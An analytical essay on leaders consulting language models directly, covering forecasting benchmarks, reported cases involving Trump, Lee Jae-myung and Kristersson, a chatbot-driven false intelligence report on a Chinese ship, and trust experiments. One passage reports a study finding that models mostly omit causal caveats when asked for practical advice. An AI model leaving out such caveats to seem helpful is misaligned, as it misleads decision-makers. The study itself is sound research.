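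The threshold depends on the stakes. At 55%, the good warnings add 1.4 right answers and the false alarms lose 2. But if a mistake on an out-of-range question does three times as much damage as a mistake on a routine question, the good warnings count for 4.2 against the 2 lost, and the analyst is still worth having. The analyst or the specialists might also improve by using the new model themselves.

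### How well language models forecast

Tests of AI forecasting give some idea of which version of the example is closer to reality. They usually compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. The questions come from data series such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system, built by Cassi AI, searches for news, has several language models make forecasts and uses another to combine them.

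The institute acknowledges that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that it has to estimate how the same forecasters would do now. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the forecasters mostly worked alone, although they do better in teams. It also objects that decision-makers don't ask questions like whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company has an obvious interest here, but both objections are reasonable.

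Some of the systems' accuracy may also come from prices set by other people. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined ForecastBench's market questions, which show forecasters the current price. By 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. The superforecasters had not either, so these questions are weak evidence of who has better judgement when there is no market to consult.

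According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and they were still ahead of individual systems in May 2026. In a simple projection, basic systems overtake the professionals around June 2027.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in Hindustan Times. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions extend only four months ahead.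 But most government analysts are not superforecasters, and an analyst who often overruled such a system on short-range questions would probably make the forecasts worse.

An ordinary chatbot is not one of these specialised systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. It predicts that the general models will match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

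Policy choices also need conditional forecasts. A president wants to know what will happen if the government imposes sanctions and what will happen if it does not. When the institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The researchers thought the systems were still behind superforecasters in 2026 and were preparing a new test.

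Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose half of all crises are severe and half are mild. Severe ones lead to war 30% of the time and mild ones 5% of the time, whether or not anyone imposes sanctions. Governments impose sanctions in 80% of severe crises and 20% of mild ones. War then follows 25% of the crises with sanctions and 10% of those without. A system that forecasts 25% and 10% is perfectly calibrated, but a president would be wrong to conclude from those forecasts that sanctions cause war. An analyst could explain that governments impose sanctions more often in crises that are already dangerous, and a language model could too if the president thought to ask.

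### The case for direct access

Language models do not have to be as good as an ideal analyst to be useful, because real staff filter results, take a long time and protect their departments. Even Kent attacked the report on the war plan because his chief of staff told him to. A minister can ask a language model a question without going through the department that would lose money if the answer were no.

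Asking a language model can also cost much less than asking human experts. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Many of a leader's questions don't justify the higher price, so without a language model the leader would often have to guess.

Some leaders already prefer a language model to their staff for certain work. Before he took office, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* in The Business Times.

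The best argument for direct access is that it gives a leader a second source to use in questioning the first. Before a briefing on missile defence, a leader without an analyst like Kent on staff could ask a language model how such studies usually go wrong. The model might suggest asking who moves last. Mistakes matter less in this use than when the model's answer could lead to a bad decision, because a bad question takes only a minute of the briefers' time.

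A second source also makes a leader less likely to miss a caveat. In the earlier example, a caveat had a 34% chance of getting through three people, and a poor system displayed it 20% of the time. A leader who used both would see it 47% of the time if the two sources failed independently. If the staff had written their briefing with the same language model, both sources would tend to miss the same caveats, and the leader would gain much less from using both.

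## Cases of leaders using models without analysts, from 1982 to 2026

Leaders were using computers without an analyst's help forty years before ChatGPT. The early users ran companies and mostly looked up figures about businesses they knew well. Presidents and ministers have since asked language models harder questions, and they are often less able to check the answers.

### Terminals on chief executives' desks

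In *The CEO Goes On-Line* (Harvard Business Review, 1982), John Rockart and Michael Treacy described 16 companies in which at least one of the top three officers regularly used a computer personally. Ben Heineman, who ran the conglomerate Northwest Industries, spent a few hours at his terminal almost every day, reading reports on the group's companies and doing his own analyses. Rockart and Treacy called such a set-up an executive information system.

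Heineman believed that working with the details helped him ask the right questions and recognise wrong answers. If the screen had shown one of his companies doubling its sales in a month, he could have guessed that somebody had made a typing error. He no longer needed an analyst to write each report, but the systems in the study still came with support staff who maintained them and assisted the executives.

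A year later, Mary Culnan's *Chauffeured Versus End User Access to Commercial Databases* (1983) compared searching a database directly with using a "chauffeur", a trained person who searched on someone else's behalf. The study looked at how people's tasks and individual differences affected their use of each method. It did not test whether people who searched for themselves trusted the results too much. The word "chauffeur" suggests an operator who carries out requests without questioning them. Losing such an operator harms a leader much less than losing an analyst who would have said that the question was wrong.

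### Covid-19 projections on a public website

In the spring of 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published projections of Covid-19 deaths and hospital bed needs for the United States and every state on a public website. State officials consulted the website, and Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, cited the projections at briefings.

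The first version fitted a bell-shaped curve to deaths rather than representing how the virus passed from person to person. It took the curve's shape from places where the epidemic had already peaked, such as Wuhan in China. A bell curve falls as fast as it rises, so the model tended to project a quick end to the first wave. In early April, it projected about 60,000 American deaths by August, but the country passed that number before the end of April.

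Epidemiologists objected within weeks. *Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020) warned that the curve-fitting method was a poor basis for long-range projections, and that its apparent certainty would be seductive to people desperate to know what was coming. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant et al., 2020) checked the 95% ranges that IHME had published around its daily forecasts. Such ranges should miss the true number 5% of the time, but those from the first version of the model missed the next day's deaths as much as 70% of the time.

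Christopher Murray, IHME's director, replied that planners need a definite forecast, and that academics who hedge are no use to a hospital deciding how many ventilators to order. The hospital does have to order some number, but it also needs to know how many spares to keep, and too narrow a range leads it to keep too few. In May, IHME added a model of transmission and nearly doubled its forecast of deaths.

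On 5 May 2020, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a chart of daily Covid-19 deaths that included a curve labelled "cubic fit", made by the economist Kevin Hassett. The day before, the Washington Post had reported that, according to people who knew of Hassett's model, it showed deaths falling almost to zero by 15 May. In mid-May, more than a thousand Americans a day were still dying of the disease.

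A cubic is a curve with four adjustable numbers. It can follow past data closely, but none of the four numbers stands for infections or for how often people meet. Beyond the last data point, the curve usually shoots up or plunges. Epidemiologists and economists ridiculed the chart. The council replied that the curve only smoothed irregular data to show the trend, and Hassett denied having forecast that deaths would stop. That is a fair defence of the part of the curve that covered the past, but the chart also extended the curve into the future, where readers naturally took it for a forecast.

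Both episodes were only partial cases of leaders losing their expert intermediaries. Birx was a physician with long experience of epidemics, and Hassett was himself an intermediary, though he knew more about fitting curves than about viruses. But an official could now use a projection without speaking to anyone who had made it. The epidemiologists had to publish their caveats in journals and newspapers and hope that the right people read them.

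### Leaders who have described their own use

Peter Kyle is one of the few politicians whose prompts are public. New Scientist obtained some of his ChatGPT history under freedom of information law and published it in March 2025, when he was Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department said ChatGPT did not replace the advice he routinely received from officials.

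A bad answer about podcasts would have wasted an afternoon of Kyle's time, but his question about small businesses was closer to policy. A minister who believes that firms lack money will choose a different remedy from one who believes they lack skills. The released prompts do not show what Kyle did with the answer, or whether he had asked his officials the same question. British ministers reported no such official use in 2026, which could mean that they avoided chatbots or regarded their use as private.

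Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a "second opinion". He asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said that he did not enter sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, warned that relying on such systems for simple things could lead to overconfidence in them. Her worry is plausible, but the phrase "second opinion" implies that Kristersson already had a first one from somebody else.

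In October 2025, Business Insider reported remarks by Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea. He told reporters that "Chat and I" had become "really close lately". He said he was using AI to build models that would help him and others make better decisions, including personal decisions that affected their organisation and its readiness. He did not describe a particular decision or say what his staff thought of the answers. A general has a large staff, so his remarks are better evidence that he liked the tool than that he had stopped consulting people.

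In 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, went further and published a chatbot's answer during a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* reports that the answer, from Google's Gemini, supported his position. Opposition politicians criticised him for taking a constitutional question to a chatbot. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make a government decision.

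Na Kyung-won, an opposition member of parliament, then asked Gemini about the issue herself. The reply included a warning that using the president's supervisory authority to justify the agency heads' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. She accused Lee of wording his question to get the answer he wanted. He may have done so, but The Korea Times also cites two researchers, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who point out that chatbots can give different replies to identical questions. The two replies may also be compatible, since a practice can be lawful and still threaten neutrality.

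This is the only one of these cases in which outsiders could judge how a leader had used an answer, because Lee published it. A political opponent then did some of an analyst's work by asking the question another way. She had every reason to do so, but could only do it after Lee had used the answer. Most leaders don't give their opponents that opportunity. When reporters asked Donald Trump how he used AI, for example, he said, "Well, I don't want to tell you that."

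### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

Most of what is publicly known about Trump's use of models comes from one unnamed official. *What Trump Has Built*, a TIME profile (Cortellessa, 2026), describes a meeting between Trump and Elon Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. The official, who was present, said Trump spent hours asking Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and legacy. American forces were attacking Venezuelan boats at the time, and Trump asked it how Venezuelans might react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro.

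Grok reportedly replied that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized him on 3 January 2026. Street celebrations followed, and Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was "ingenious".

There is no evidence that Grok's answer determined whether the operation went ahead, as The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* points out. Știrile ProTV's *Trump l-a întrebat pe Grok ce s-ar întâmpla* notes that TIME's account does not say that Grok recommended the capture. The United States was also putting heavy pressure on Maduro before the meeting. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* lists a military operation against drug cartels, a maritime blockade and the designation of Maduro's government as a terrorist organisation. Trump may already have been close to a decision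 and looking for reassurance.

Nobody has published the conversation, so Trump's exact wording and any caveats in the reply are unknown. It is also unclear from the reports whether his intelligence agencies had given him the same forecast. If they had, Grok was a second opinion, as ChatGPT was for Kristersson. If he had asked nobody else, this would be the clearest known case of a leader using a language model in place of analysts on a question of war.

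Musk, the owner of Grok, was in the room when Trump used the chatbot. He could presumably have explained how it worked, but he had a commercial interest in impressing the president, so he was badly placed to tell Trump to distrust it.

An analyst might have challenged the question, because whether crowds would celebrate matters less to a military operation than whether the army would fight and who would govern afterwards. Even a perfect forecast of the celebrations would not have shown Trump who would govern. Maduro's former vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, ended up in power, according to RTVI's *Трамп перед захватом Мадуро встретился с Маском и советовался с Grok*, a Russian-language report on the profile.

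### How little one right answer shows

Suppose a leader thinks a new source is equally likely to be good or poor. A good source is right 90% of the time, and a poor one is right 50% of the time. Out of 100 good sources and 100 poor ones, 90 good and 50 poor would get their first question right. After one right answer, the chance that the source is good is therefore 90 out of 140, or 64%. That modest rise from 50% is far from enough to justify calling the source "ingenious".

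Even 64% is too high if the question was easy. Maduro had claimed victory in a 2024 election widely regarded as stolen, and millions of Venezuelans had left the country. A poor source could easily have said that many people would be glad to see him go. If good and poor sources would both have given that answer, it doesn't help the leader tell them apart, and the chance stays at 50%.

The table gives the chance that the source is good after different results. A good source is right 90% of the time in every column, but how often a poor source gets such questions right varies by column.

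| Results so far | Poor source right 50% of the time | Poor source right 80% of the time | Poor source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 64% | 53% | 50% |
| Five right answers | 95% | 64% | 50% |
| One right and one wrong | 26% | 36% | 50% |

Five right answers would justify a good deal of trust only if the questions were hard. Wrong answers are more informative than right ones. In the first column, a source needs three right answers to make up for each wrong one. A leader judging a language model should therefore look for its mistakes, which is roughly what Kent did with other people's studies.

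The calculation also assumes that the leader counts every answer. Trump reportedly asked questions for hours, and only one answer has become well known. A poor source that answers ten questions has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one right, so someone who remembers only the best answer will have a success story almost regardless of the source.

Grok's forecast was also hard to get wrong, because "many" could mean ten thousand people or ten million. IBTimes UK reported that Venezuelans celebrated in large numbers across the country, while the Democrats who later wrote to Trump mentioned only exiles in the United States. The forecast fits both descriptions. A poll could have tested a forecast that 60% of Venezuelans would approve of the capture a month later.

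Grok may still have given Trump a fair summary of Venezuelan opinion. The same reasoning applies to the operation. According to RTVI, the TIME profile argued that success in Venezuela convinced Trump that bold decisions succeed where caution has failed, and that his later attack on Iran showed how quickly such confidence can become overconfidence. If so, the operation probably did more than Grok to make him overconfident.

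### The demand for the records

On 28 October 2026, senior House Democrats Jamie Raskin of the Judiciary Committee and Robert Garcia of the Oversight Committee wrote to Trump about his use of chatbots (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties. They argued that any prompts he or his staff had entered in the course of those duties, and the replies, belong to the United States under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. The letter names Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

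Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that they wanted to know whether the White House keeps records of conversations on commercial platforms, and whether the companies can retain those conversations or use them to train models. They also asked for a description of Trump's own use of the platforms, including any use in front of outsiders such as Musk.

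Parts of the letter go beyond the evidence. It says Trump "consulted Grok—but not Congress" on the military deployment, although the only reported question about the deployment concerned public reaction. It also raises Musk's business interests in China, which backed Maduro. That is a sensible general worry about a privately owned adviser, but Grok's reported answer was hardly favourable to Maduro.

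A White House official told Politico that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. Which records that covers depends on what the administration thinks the law requires. In April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act was unconstitutional. House Democrats' Litigation Task Force called that opinion "fundamentally flawed" and filed a brief in a lawsuit brought by historians who want to protect the records. Good Morning America reported that, according to a White House spokeswoman, the White House's new policy would preserve "important records", but officials could decide that chatbot sessions are not important.

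Federal agencies have a similar choice about which AI results to keep. National Archives guidance says they should keep those they rely on for decisions, but FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* notes that each agency judges when using AI for personal convenience has become official business. An official who asks a chatbot a casual question may not realise until much later that the answer influenced a decision.

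By early December, there was no public sign that the White House had given the briefing. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). Raskin, who is due to chair the Judiciary Committee, has kept pressing on records, and in November he demanded that several agencies preserve official messages sent on apps such as Signal, according to the Associated Press text in Head Topics' *House Democrat investigates government agencies’ use of messaging apps*.

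A subpoena can produce a conversation only if someone kept a record of it. Public reports do not specify whose device or account Trump used in December 2025. If it was Musk's, the White House may never have had a copy of the conversation.

### From the president's office to three million staff

The US military has made language models available to a far larger group than heads of government. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, unveiled the GenAI.mil chatbot in December 2025. The following month, he published a strategy for giving advanced AI tools to the department's three million civilian and military staff "at all classification levels", according to *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* in The Indian Express. Three million is the number of staff the plan covers, not the number who use the tools.

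After Hegseth defended a second strike that killed survivors of an attack on a suspected drug boat, an early user of GenAI.mil described a similar hypothetical case to its chatbot. The chatbot called the hypothetical strike "unambiguously illegal", according to The New Republic's *Pete Hegseth's Own AI Bot Backfires on His Boat Strikes*. The evidence was a screenshot on Reddit, which may not be genuine. If it is, the user got an answer that a junior officer might have hesitated to give.

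Grok is spreading through the government too. According to Știrile ProTV, the Pentagon's head of AI said in June 2026 that the department had used Grok to help deploy forces and select targets during the war with Iran. FedScoop reports that the health department, the Treasury and the government's personnel office also use it to varying degrees. Many people with access to these systems are analysts and staff officers, who are intermediaries themselves.

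### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an American analyst used a chatbot to interpret intelligence about a Chinese ship and wrongly concluded that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme through the Middle East. The analyst's report circulated through the military during the war with Iran, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

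The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

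The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because the usual format made a chatbot's claim look like the work of trained people who had followed normal procedures. A cautious reader who saw the same claim in a chatbot's reply might have asked how it was reached. The Iraq dossier gained false authority in a similar way from the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee. The AI case was also an extreme example of uncertainty absorption, because readers could not see that the main judgement had come from a machine.

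Unnamed officials caught the error by looking more closely at the intelligence behind the report. CNN did not report their jobs or what made them suspicious, so it is unclear whether they were doing a routine check or had a lucky hunch. They do not appear to have needed any special knowledge of language models, and the analyst could have done the same check before sending the report.

This case suggests that having an analyst between a leader and a model is not always enough to keep the leader safe, since the analyst passed on the chatbot's mistake in a more convincing form. Other people stopped the operation because they examined the evidence in time. A commander who had asked the chatbot directly and acted at once would not have had that check.

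CNN's sources gave several reasons why an analyst might not check an AI tool's output. Some intelligence officials said that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Officials also said that there was no single standard for verifying the tools' output. These are insiders' opinions rather than measurements, and the one about younger analysts may partly reflect a common complaint that older colleagues make about younger ones.

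CNN's story relies on four unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command that supplied the underlying intelligence responded to its questions. One source called the report "entirely false" and another said that it "almost started a war". Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the senators' own material does not independently establish what happened. AI's role in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is also disputed. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a former head of military AI, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

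It is hard to judge a chatbot's accuracy from one failure or one success. Journalists had good reason to report a near-collision with China but no reason to report the ships that analysts identified correctly. If analysts wrote 1,000 reports with a system that was right 99% of the time, about ten would be wrong, and one of those might send aircraft into the air. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no rate. To judge whether the chatbot made matters worse, investigators would also need to know how often analysts misidentify a cargo without a chatbot.

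## Experiments on expertise and trust in AI advice

In an experiment, researchers know which of a machine's answers are wrong, so they can measure how often people accept them. The case of the Chinese ship could not show this. Experiments can also test the first premise, that people close to a model know its limits better than its users do, by checking whether people who know more about AI are better at deciding when to follow its advice.

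### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in a political science journal in 2024, describes an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a military aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures and then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten harder ones, in which something hid part of the aircraft.

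After most answers, a "team member" offered advice and participants could change their answers. The experiment randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had completed extensive testing or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1. The score combined two quiz questions, how much the person had heard about AI, and their experience of programming and using AI products. The chance that a person changed their answer after advice from the AI was 20% at the lowest scores, 25% at middling scores and 16% at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because people who know a little about AI believe they understand it but cannot yet recognise its limits.

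The drop among the highest scorers is smaller than it looks. The published formula gives 16% only for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest actual score, about 0.9, it gives roughly 19%, almost the same as for beginners. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about real experts.

Changing an answer is also not necessarily a sign of over-trust, because the advice was often right. Among people who had done badly in practice and had little AI background, about half of the changes prompted by the AI turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the other half did the reverse. Among those who had done badly but had the most AI background, nearly 70% of the changes were improvements. So people who know more about AI may follow its advice about as often as beginners do, but be better at choosing when to follow it. This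 supports the first premise, at least for people who are not very good at the task.

### The two curves compared

MacKenzie's curve plots doubt and dips in the middle, while Horowitz and Kahn's plots reliance and peaks there, so both show the greatest trust in the middle. But the air force generals in MacKenzie's trough had a stake in the missiles, whereas the people in the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve had nothing to gain from the algorithm and simply knew a little about AI.

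The people at the ends of the two curves also differ. MacKenzie's most distant doubters opposed the missiles, while Horowitz and Kahn's beginners had heard little about AI. The people at the other end of MacKenzie's curve knew how the accuracy figure was produced. Nobody in the aircraft experiment had built or tested the algorithm, so even a computer scientist in the experiment knew no more about its weak points than anyone else. The experiment therefore cannot confirm MacKenzie's claim, even though the curves have the same shape. To check the claim, researchers would need some participants who had helped test the algorithm and others whose careers depended on it.

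### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main comparison used the five easier pictures, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

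The public changed a right answer to a wrong one in 9.0% of the rounds with AI advice, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. These figures understate the risk because they include rounds in which the advice was right. The estimated chance of following wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as age and sex, was 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when their adviser was described as better tested. They did so in 8.5% of rounds when it had completed extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in training. The description made almost no difference to the public, who changed their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds respectively. This matters for the second premise because a warning lowers trust only if the listener acts on it. An analyst who told the public group that a system was still in training might not have reduced their reliance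 on it.

It is less clear that AI knowledge made the cadets better at resisting wrong advice. Their average AI background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the public. But once the analysis controlled for whether someone was a cadet or a member of the public, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets' military training may have helped, or West Point may select careful people. Kahn and colleagues favour the training explanation but say they cannot prove it. In addition, the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people became familiar with ChatGPT in between.

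The cadets' mixed opinions of AI suggest some understanding of it. They were more excited about AI than the public was and saw more benefits, but also worried more about its dangers. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

According to the study, cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1%. That would make them less gullible than the public but no more willing to accept correct advice. The cadets' figure is doubtful because it comes from 516 rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% = 519). So it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and to count cadets who kept that answer as having rejected the advice.

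### Less knowledge, more enthusiasm

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were usually more interested in using it. By contrast, all 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question multiple-choice test about AI and rated how much of four writing assignments they would let a chatbot do, from 1 (not using it at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Ten more correct answers were associated with a rating about half a point lower.

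Other studies in the set covered people's past use of AI tools and whether they preferred a person or an AI to do various tasks. A comparison of 27 countries found the same pattern, although adjusting for how developed the countries were removed about 40% of the difference.

Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems more magical to people who do not know how it works. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more interested in AI products, even though they thought AI less capable and feared it more.

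The pattern appeared for tasks that people associate with human qualities such as humour or emotion, and reversed for tasks that seem to need only logic or calculation. A leader who knew little about AI might therefore be especially drawn to asking a chatbot how a foreign public would feel, and less drawn to asking it for a budget estimate. This is an inference from studies of students and consumers, which show a link between knowledge and interest but do not prove that one causes the other.

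### Judging one's own answers

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans tried to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. A large group in an earlier study averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI, and ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

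Participants also overestimated the chatbot, estimating on average that it would have solved nearly 18 problems by itself, about four too many. This is a more direct sign of over-trust in AI than their misjudgment of their own scores. It also helps explain why they misjudged their scores, since 145 of the 246 described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and taking its answer.

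People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their own scores by more. The correlation was 0.21, so differences in claimed knowledge account for only about 4% of the differences in overestimation. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and someone who exaggerates it may exaggerate their test score too. This would produce a correlation even if real knowledge did not increase overestimation. Tully and colleagues avoided this problem by using tests with right and wrong answers.

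Another result from the same study is more relevant to the first premise. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, averaging 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person would have been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who claimed more AI knowledge were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, and a leader needs good resolution to know which answers to check.

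The second experiment weakens the case that AI caused the overestimation. Participants could earn a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately. The 245 who used ChatGPT overestimated by 3.8 points, and the 207 who worked alone overestimated by 3.9. AI raised people's scores, and their estimates rose by about the same amount. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a press release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

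People do not always overestimate their own performance either. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a final test. On average, they underestimated their scores, by 0.9 points in the group that had no AI and 0.5 points in the group that had only the AI. The differences between the five groups were small enough to be due to chance. So whether people overestimate their performance may depend more on the test than on whether they used AI.

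### How the findings fit together

These studies seem to conflict only if we treat wanting to use AI, following its advice and judging one's own work as forms of trust.

| What the study measured | What went with more AI knowledge |
|---|---|
| Wanting to use AI (Tully and colleagues) | Less interest, except in tasks that seem to need only logic or calculation |
| Changing an answer on AI advice (Horowitz and Kahn) | More changes at first, then fewer |
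| Estimating one's own score (Fernandes and colleagues) | Slightly more overestimation, with knowledge rated by the participants themselves |

People who overestimate their own performance may rely on AI too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that, among 249 people who solved logic problems with an AI system's help, those who overestimated their performance were less willing to accept its advice. An overconfident minister could therefore ignore a good answer from a chatbot, while a more modest one could accept a bad answer.

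An invented example shows how the three measures can combine. Suppose a minister who knows little about AI asks a chatbot 80 out of 100 questions, and a colleague who knows more asks it only 40. The chatbot gets a fifth of its answers wrong, so the first minister sees 16 wrong answers and the second sees 8. If they accept wrong answers at the rates estimated for the public and the cadets, the first makes about three mistakes (16 × 0.18) and the second fewer than one (8 × 0.08), though both might believe they had made none. Most of this difference comes from how readily they accept wrong answers, and the rest from how often they ask.

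### What readers cannot see in an answer

People might misjudge a language model's answers because the answers leave out information that the system has. Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which give some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. The researchers showed people a model's answers with its usual explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's own probabilities did.

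Longer explanations made people more confident even when they did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's probabilities, people's judgements improved. So part of the over-trust came from how the answers were written, and readers could correct for it once they had the missing information. But the study used quiz questions with known answers, and a model's probabilities may be a much poorer guide to whether sanctions will work.

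The kind of question also affects which doubts a model mentions. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested four recent models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on six business cases in which two things were correlated but the evidence did not show that one caused the other. For example, a company's most productive teams might use AI the most, but they might have been the most productive before they started using it. When the prompt asked for an academic assessment, 92–100% of replies included a warning about causation, compared with only 7–18% when it asked for practical advice.

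Leaders usually want practical advice, and all four models fell below 20% in Okumura's practical cases. In the earlier example of lost caveats, a system with a rate of 20% did worse than a three-person chain of staff.

When Okumura asked the models to reconsider the judgement from the perspective of causal relationships, 71–100% of the replies that had left out the warning now included it. An analyst who knew to ask for this could have obtained the warning without knowing anything about how the model was trained. But the evidence was weak in all six cases, so the study cannot show whether the models would also add the warning when the evidence was strong. A warning that appeared every time would do little to help a leader decide which advice to act on.

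### Executives who asked ChatGPT or each other

The closest test of asking a machine instead of people comes from business. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), a Harvard Business Review article, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders describe an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives. Each looked at the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and forecast the price a month later. Some then discussed their forecasts with one another, while others consulted ChatGPT. Everyone could then revise their forecast.

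The executives who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious. The ChatGPT group also made worse forecasts. The executives were used to making decisions, so they are more like leaders than the students and online volunteers in most other studies are.

The result is still weak evidence of what a leader loses without an analyst. One company's share price is very hard to predict a month ahead, and an optimistic forecast can look foolish or shrewd depending on the month. The models have also changed, and specialised AI systems now forecast much better than the chatbots of that time. A fair repeat of the experiment would use many companies, months in which prices rose as well as fell, and a current model.

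The executives' peers were not analysts and had no special knowledge of ChatGPT or any other model. If talking to them helped, it may have been because people who disagree make one another less certain. That would weaken the fourth premise, that nothing else does the analysts' work, since any group of colleagues willing to argue could do some of it. The experiment also had no group that consulted ChatGPT and then discussed its answer, which is how a leader with a good staff would probably use it.

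### Officials, leaders and the missing trial

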